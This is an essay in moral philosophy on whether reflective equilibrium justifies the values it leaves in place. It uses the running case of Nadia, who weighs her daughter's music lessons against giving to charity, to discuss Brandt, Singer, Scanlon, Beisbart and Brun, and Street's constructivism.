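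Daniel Hausman answered that economists can speak of purified preferences without believing in a little agent inside the head. Benjamin and colleagues quote his description of such preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to an actual person. Hausman adds that the idea is little use unless we can learn something about these preferences from behaviour, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to do so.

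This reply removes the metaphysical problem but leaves a practical one. An account that a person affirms is a good guide to what matters to her if she would still affirm it next month, or after hearing the case against it. People probably would on some questions, but the experiments on order effects, altered answers and opposing arguments suggest that on others they might affirm whichever account they met first.

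A revised choice is easier to trust when the person can identify her mistake without mentioning the rule she broke. A student who chose an investment because she thought half of a half was a third got the arithmetic wrong, so her revised choice is a better guide to what she wanted. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden can accept this, since they don't deny that people miscalculate. Savage's case is harder because he knew the odds on every ticket before he changed his mind. The only error he could point to was breaking the sure-thing principle, and Allais denied that this was an error.

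If Nadia had misread the music teacher's bill as £95 and then learned that it was £950, she would be correcting a mistake by changing her mind. But if she condemns the lessons only because her friend pointed out that her verdict conflicted with her principle, she can't tell from the change alone whether she has discovered what she valued. She could wait a month, think about the lessons before the principle this time, and ask someone who disagrees with her friend to argue the other side. If she reaches the same conclusion again, it is less likely to be an accident of that one conversation.

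## Does coherence after reflection justify the values it leaves in place?

Suppose Nadia waits the month, hears the other side and reaches the same conclusion. She has settled on the principle that people should look after whoever they are best placed to help, and she no longer accepts a strict duty to relieve the most suffering. She pays for the lessons, gives to the charity each month, and approves of how much she now cares about strangers. Her friend can't find a contradiction in her views, but he can still ask whether she was right to buy the lessons or has only made her views consistent.

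### Confidence and credibility

Richard Brandt thought that reaching such a state proved very little. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he complained that nobody had given a reason to think a person's confidence in a moral belief matches its credibility (how much reason there is to think it true). If Nadia began with beliefs that had no credibility, making them consistent may have only produced a consistent fiction. Brandt later called the method "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

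The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is mainly a problem for narrow equilibrium. Nadia has done more than reshuffle her starting views, because she considered rival principles and the arguments for them and adopted a principle she didn't hold before. But an argument could move her only if she already found its premises convincing, and Brandt can ask what makes those premises credible.

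A comparison with witnesses makes the problem clearer. Suppose several people independently answer the same yes-or-no question, and that before they speak either answer is equally likely. If each witness is right with probability *r*, and all *n* of them agree, the probability that they are right is

*r*ⁿ / (*r*ⁿ + (1 − *r*)ⁿ).

| Reliability of each witness (*r*) | One witness | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
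|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 12% |

Agreement among witnesses makes their testimony much more believable, even if each is only slightly reliable. It adds nothing if they are guessing, and it is evidence against what they say if they tend to be wrong. The witnesses also have to be independent. Nadia's judgments about her daughter, her colleague and the man downstairs all come from one upbringing, so they may not be independent enough for their agreement to add much support.

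Some defenders of the method accept this. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that Nelson Goodman conceded in 1952 that coherence can increase the credibility beliefs have but can't create it. They therefore require some of a person's final beliefs to have independent credibility, though not enough to justify those beliefs on its own. They also think people can usually tell, to some degree, which of their beliefs are credible, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume so.

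That assumption is safest where people can check their judgments. Someone who misjudges distances will soon bump into something, but a parent who misjudges how much a stranger's illness matters gets no comparable sign of the error.

### The coherent killer

Kelly and McGrath supported Brandt's point with an extreme case in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagined someone whose considered judgments include the judgment that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. He may meet all of Rawls's conditions for considered judgments, which don't restrict what a person may believe. If he reflects without making a mistake, he could reach an equilibrium that still contains the judgment. Kelly and McGrath concluded that a person can follow the method faithfully and end up with unreasonable beliefs.

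In a handbook chapter on the method, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) report Yuri Cath's reply that a single monstrous judgment would probably not survive among ordinary beliefs about pain and fairness. To keep it, the killer would need many other strange convictions, and strange background theories to support them. Cath thinks such a person would be terribly wrong but doubts that they would also be unreasonable.

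Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had raised a similar problem in 1980 using a common mistake. Many gamblers believe that after a run of reds, black is due. A gambler could adopt that as a principle, and it would fit his judgments about particular spins. Beisbart and Brun answer that wide equilibrium also requires him to consider probability theory, which has persuaded many people to give up the fallacy. This answer works because probability theory is well supported. The killer has no equally well-supported moral theory to consult, and if he reads Kant he may disagree.

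T. M. Scanlon distinguishes completing the search for equilibrium from being justified in accepting the result. A person can be well informed and search conscientiously without being justified in accepting the principles he reaches, and even if he is, the principles themselves may not be justified. When someone else reaches a different equilibrium, Scanlon would have us check whether we started from different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. Wherever we differed, he would have us ask who made the better decision and whether we ought to change our own minds.

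So nobody has to call the killer's view justified merely because it is coherent. But Scanlon's answer raises a problem. If Nadia rejects the killer's equilibrium because he made bad decisions in reaching it, then the justification for her own depends largely on her having made good ones. She has to use her own judgment to recognise good decisions, and the killer would use his own judgment to assess her decisions.

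Nadia's grandmother believed that a decent woman wants nothing for herself. This example is more troubling because the belief was quite ordinary. It fitted her other judgments, her religion and what her neighbours took to be the facts about women. Nadia can identify where their views diverged, and can say that her grandmother had never heard the opposing case from anyone she trusted. This is a better criticism than "I start from different judgments", because her grandmother might have accepted it.

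Critics such as Peter Singer and R. M. Hare thought that cases like these made the method relativist or subjectivist. Beisbart and Brun reply that two people with different evidence can be justified in holding incompatible beliefs about any subject, including physics, but this doesn't make both beliefs true. Scanlon adds that if we examine two equilibria and find no fault in either, we should conclude that they are equally justified. He calls this pluralism, and thinks that judging two views equally justified is no less objective than judging one better justified.

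Folke Tersman wants disagreement to have an effect earlier. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) explain in their introduction to a collection on the method, he argues that a judgment should no longer count as considered if an equally competent person disagrees with it. Nadia's friend is informed and calm, and he thinks she should have sent the money, so on Tersman's view she should start by setting aside her verdict on the lessons. Tersman admits that when people start from fewer judgments, those judgments are less likely to point to a single answer.

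### Where moral judgments come from

Singer objected in 1974 by asking why we shouldn't assume that our judgments about particular cases come from abandoned religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive. If they do, he thought we would do best to forget them and start again from principles as close to self-evident as possible.

In 2005 Singer added evidence from a brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley than when they considered diverting it. Singer argued that for most of human evolution people could kill only at close quarters, so they evolved a horror of killing by pushing someone but not of killing by flipping a switch. He thought this difference in our reactions was not evidence about right and wrong, because how long a way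 of killing has been possible makes no moral difference.

Butterfill makes a related argument in his lecture notes on moral psychology. He says the judgments people make without inference come indirectly from fast mental processes, which trade accuracy for speed and work well enough for everyday purposes within a limited range. Using reflective equilibrium to find the principles behind these judgments, and then generalising them, is roughly what Aristotle's followers did when they built a physics on how moving objects seem to behave. If this is right, Nadia should trust her quick judgments about people in front of her more than a principle that extends them to strangers abroad.

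Nadia's friend could use Singer's kind of argument against her. Parents who neglected their children left fewer descendants, so natural selection would have made Nadia put her daughter first whether or not she ought to. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reply that an evolutionary cause discredits a belief only if what evolution favoured has nothing to do with what is good, and nobody can decide that without relying on some moral beliefs. They cite David Enoch's point that survival does seem to be good and pain bad, so on these matters evolution has led people to roughly the right beliefs. Devotion to one's children may be another such case, or it may be a bias. Nadia and her friend disagree about which it is, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't settle the question.

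A judgment's origin matters more when both sides agree that its cause is irrelevant to whether it is correct. If Nadia learned that she had sided with a charity because its letter came on heavier paper, she would discount her judgment immediately. Defenders of the method point out that she would be using a psychological theory to correct a judgment, as wide equilibrium requires. But this only helps people who know about the influence. A man who doesn't know that disgust has shaped his view of his neighbours may keep that view and adjust his other judgments to fit it.

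Singer's alternative has a similar weakness. Beisbart and Brun note that he describes his own basic principles as "rational intuitions", and Kauppinen and Hirvelä think that abstract principles that seem true on reflection can lead to abhorrent conclusions even more easily than bad judgments about cases can. Nadia learned the principle of equal concern at nine from a teacher she admired. That origin makes the principle no more trustworthy than a mother's love, so Singer would need some further reason to keep the principle and discard the love.

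### Does the method exclude anything?

Defenders of reflective equilibrium have answered several critics by accepting the criticism and adding it to the list of things to reflect on. Singer said this made the method "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz said it led back to ordinary argument about which methods and theories are best, and so wasn't a method in moral philosophy. In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), Tristram McPherson similarly argues that the method neither explains how moral knowledge is possible nor gives philosophers an informative way to settle their main disputes about method.

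Scanlon thinks the charge of emptiness is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. He describes the method as "a level playing field" on which principles and judgments of every degree of generality compete. It therefore rules out treating any class of beliefs as already justified on another basis, as Singer's self-evident principles would be. It also rules out excluding any class of considered judgments from the start, as Singer wanted to do with judgments about cases.

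Scanlon's rule is a real but small restriction, because it determines which beliefs Nadia must consider but not which she must give up. She cannot treat equal concern as an axiom, and her friend cannot throw out her verdict on the lessons before they have discussed it. But if Singer's arguments convinced her during reflection, she could still discard all her judgments about cases, as he wanted her to do from the start.

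Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe an objection to many versions of reflective equilibrium: a person could reach equilibrium just by coming to believe that her principles and judgments fit together, even if they don't. Defenders will call this cheating, but if she alone decides what counts as cheating, she can revise that belief too. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that a useful version must require real coherence and limit how she may adjust her beliefs.

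### One version for every objection

Beisbart and Brun noticed that defenders of the method tend to answer each objection with a different version of it. For example, an answer to the charge of conservatism might strengthen the charge of emptiness. They therefore looked for one version that could answer eight common objections together.

| Objection | Beisbart and Brun's answer |
|---|---|
| It is uninformative | Describe in detail what an equilibrium requires |
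| It relies on intuitions | Beliefs from any source may enter, and theories about memory, perception and intuition help decide which to keep |
| Bad beliefs go in, so bad beliefs come out | Background theories put pressure on bad beliefs, and some people will never reach equilibrium |
| It is too conservative | A person may revise any belief, as long as she doesn't change the subject |
| Coherence can't justify beliefs | Some of the final beliefs must also have credibility of their own |
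| It doesn't lead to truth | Its aim is to understand a subject by means of a theory |
| It can have several results | Every theory of justification allows this |
| It is too demanding | Equilibrium is an ideal that people can approach |

The resulting account sets four conditions for an equilibrium. The person's beliefs, theory and background theories must cohere. Her theory must serve her aims in inquiry, such as simplicity and wide scope. She must respect the beliefs she put into the process, and some of the beliefs she ends up with must be credible independently of the rest.

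These conditions are consistent with one another, and the account is much more definite than Rawls's. The requirement to respect one's starting beliefs is especially neat. Beisbart and Brun ask only that a person's theory still be about the same thing, not that she change as little as possible. They observe that someone who denied that promises have any force could hardly have a theory of promises. The requirement rules out the trivial strategy of picking any theory and adopting whatever it implies.

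It is harder to apply to Nadia. Her friend might say that parents owe their own children nothing beyond what would do the most good overall. He may have a surprising theory of parental duty, or he may no longer be talking about parental duty. Nadia could be tempted to choose the second description because then she wouldn't have to answer him.

Beisbart and Brun assume without proof that coherence can raise weakly credible beliefs to the level needed for justification, and they leave open how much credibility the beliefs must already have. They also say that nobody can fully assess the charge that the method is too demanding until philosophers have described the process of adjustment in more detail. Initial credibility is harder to establish for moral beliefs than for perceptual ones. A theory of perception can explain why eyesight is fairly reliable in daylight, but there is no agreed theory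 of when a moral judgment is reliable, and on Beisbart and Brun's view any such theory needs a reflective equilibrium of its own.

Their answer about truth also makes their answer about credibility less clear. A credible belief is normally one that is likely to be true. If the aim is understanding, and understanding doesn't depend only on truth, they need to explain what it means for a moral belief to be credible. They have defended the method as a way of organising and testing beliefs, but whether those beliefs are correct depends partly on what moral beliefs are about.

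### A truth beyond the standpoint, or only the standpoint

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For them, the coherence of Nadia's values is at most evidence that those values are correct. If her starting judgments were better than guesses, fitting them together should make her more confident, but they could fit perfectly and still be wrong. Some realists, including David Brink, defend reflective equilibrium as a source of this kind of evidence. The coherent killer needn't be a problem for realists either, since no method is guaranteed to find truths that don't depend on us.

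Realists can also allow that Nadia had some justified beliefs before she reached equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of someone who accepts a misguided moral theory that permits bombing civilians who threaten nobody, but who still knows that doing so is wrong. It would be odd to say that she can't know this until she has repaired her theory.

Rawls declined to take sides. He called the study of people's moral conceptions "a kind of psychology" that didn't presuppose objective moral truths.

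Sharon Street's constructivism gives coherence a much larger role. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), she holds that a person has a reason to do something if the claim that they have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) presents this as a view about what it is for such claims to be true, not just a procedure for working out what to do. In a passage that Schwartz and Velasco (2019) quote, she says the truth of a claim about reasons consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view", so on her view there is no further fact for Nadia's standpoint to match.

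Brandt asked why Nadia's starting values should be a guide to the truth. If Street is right, this question mostly disappears, because the truth about Nadia's reasons is just what follows from those values together with the facts. Nadia can still be mistaken, because she may not have noticed what follows.

Street's constructivism makes it much easier for coherent values to be correct, including terrible ones. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose chief aim is to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing else he values counts against his aim. Street accepts that this Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun and would be making no mistake. Korsgaard, who is also a constructivist, would say he has overlooked that valuing anything at all commits him to valuing humanity. Street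 doesn't think there is such a commitment.

Street can partly soften this. The real Caligula probably had other wishes that his cruelty frustrated, and a person with no such wishes would hardly resemble a human being. Nadia also has every reason, from her own standpoint, to stop Caligula and lock him up. Hopster (2017) argues that constructivists of Street's kind can account for the objective features of morality at least as well as realists can. But Street can't say that Caligula has a reason to stop that he fails to see. Many people are more certain that he has such a reason than they are of any theory about reasons, and they may reject hers on that basis.

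The two views also disagree about the case where Nadia could reach either of two equilibria, one approving of the lessons and one condemning them. A realist would say that at most one can be right about whether buying them was permissible, even if she never finds out which. On Street's view, if Nadia's standpoint supports both equally, neither verdict seems to follow from it, so there may be no right answer for her to find.

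### Why should the attitudes be improved ones?

Few philosophers who think that attitudes create value rely on people's actual attitudes. Railton appealed to a fully informed adviser, and Street to what survives scrutiny. The obvious reason, given in Philosophy Etc (2009), is that some people value crazy things, and it would be awkward to say that they should simply pursue them.

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) whether these philosophers are entitled to that move. A cook should set her kitchen scales to zero before weighing flour because the flour already has a weight, which the scales are then more likely to show. If the flour's weight were simply whatever the scales showed, she would have no such reason to adjust them. Similarly, a realist can say that informed and calm people are better at detecting what is valuable. Someone who thinks that people's attitudes create value can't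 say this, because on that view there is no value already there to detect.

Such a philosopher could say that improved attitudes give more plausible results. Enoch thought this ad hoc, because the philosopher would be adjusting her definition to fit a list of correct answers, when it was supposed to explain what makes them correct.

David Sobel offers a better reason for requiring information. If a person is wrong about what an option is, her attitude doesn't concern the thing she will actually get. Telling the man with the glass of bleach what is in it lets us learn which option he favours, without assuming that his desires should meet some outside standard.

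Sobel's reason applies to facts but not obviously to coherence. Nadia may know exactly what the lessons and the treatment would involve and still want both. Street can answer that her standard of coherence comes from the person's own judgments. Part of judging that one must pursue an end is judging that one has reason to take the necessary means, so a person who ignores the means falls short of her own judgment. That is presumably why Street resists calling her view one about ideal judgments.

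This reply is convincing about ends and means and about beliefs that can't all be true, but less so about the rest of what philosophers call coherence. Wanting the lessons doesn't commit Nadia to any view about how much her daughter's music matters compared with a stranger's health. If she reflects until she has such a view, she has gone beyond what her standpoint required. Street could accept that, but then she can't say that Nadia's new values are correct because they followed from her old ones.

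### Understanding, and explaining oneself to others

Kauppinen and Hirvelä doubt that even the best version of reflective equilibrium guarantees beliefs that are likely to be true. They still recommend it as a way of inquiring responsibly, which can give a person moral understanding and put her in a position to justify her views to others.

Understanding requires more than correct beliefs. The woman who knows that bombing civilians is wrong, but accepts a theory that permits it, can't explain why it is wrong or say in a principled way what would have to change for it to be permissible. Someone whose principles and judgments fit together can usually do both. Baumberger and Brun also connect the method with understanding a whole subject, rather than knowing separate facts about it. Wibren van der Burg adds two practical aims, right action and self-improvement. He doesn't consider the method's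 inability to deliver certainty a great loss, since our moral views will always contain mistakes.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä compare two people, Anna and Bella, to show that the method still has value when it fails. Both believe that one must occasionally kill at random. Bella has never examined the belief. Anna has considered rival principles, tested the belief against her other convictions and asked whether she formed it in unreliable conditions. It has survived because, through terrible luck, nearly everything else she believes is mistaken too. Her belief is still false and no better justified than Bella's, but it is hard to say what more she could have done.

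Anna does not understand why random killing is required, though, because it is not required. Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept that if only truths can be understood, reflective equilibrium can't guarantee understanding. They claim only that people have no better way to seek it. Anna certainly has a clear view of her own outlook, but that is valuable mostly because it gives other people something definite to argue with.

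Justifying a belief to someone is also different from being justified in holding it. Galileo had good reason to believe there were mountains on the moon, but he couldn't convince Cremonini, who refused to look through the telescope. A cult leader may convince all her followers of something none of them has good reason to believe. In his later work, Rawls said that justification is always addressed to people who disagree with us and has to begin from something both sides accept.

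Nadia and her friend agree that the stranger's illness matters as much as her daughter's would, that children need particular people to look after them, and that £950 is a lot of money to a clinic. She can now explain that she paid for the lessons because she is best placed to give her daughter this, and because the sum was modest for a family like hers. She can add that she would stop if the fee tripled or the girl lost interest. He may reply that anyone with £950 to spare is also well placed to help the clinic. She will have to answer that objection, and her principle doesn't provide an answer.
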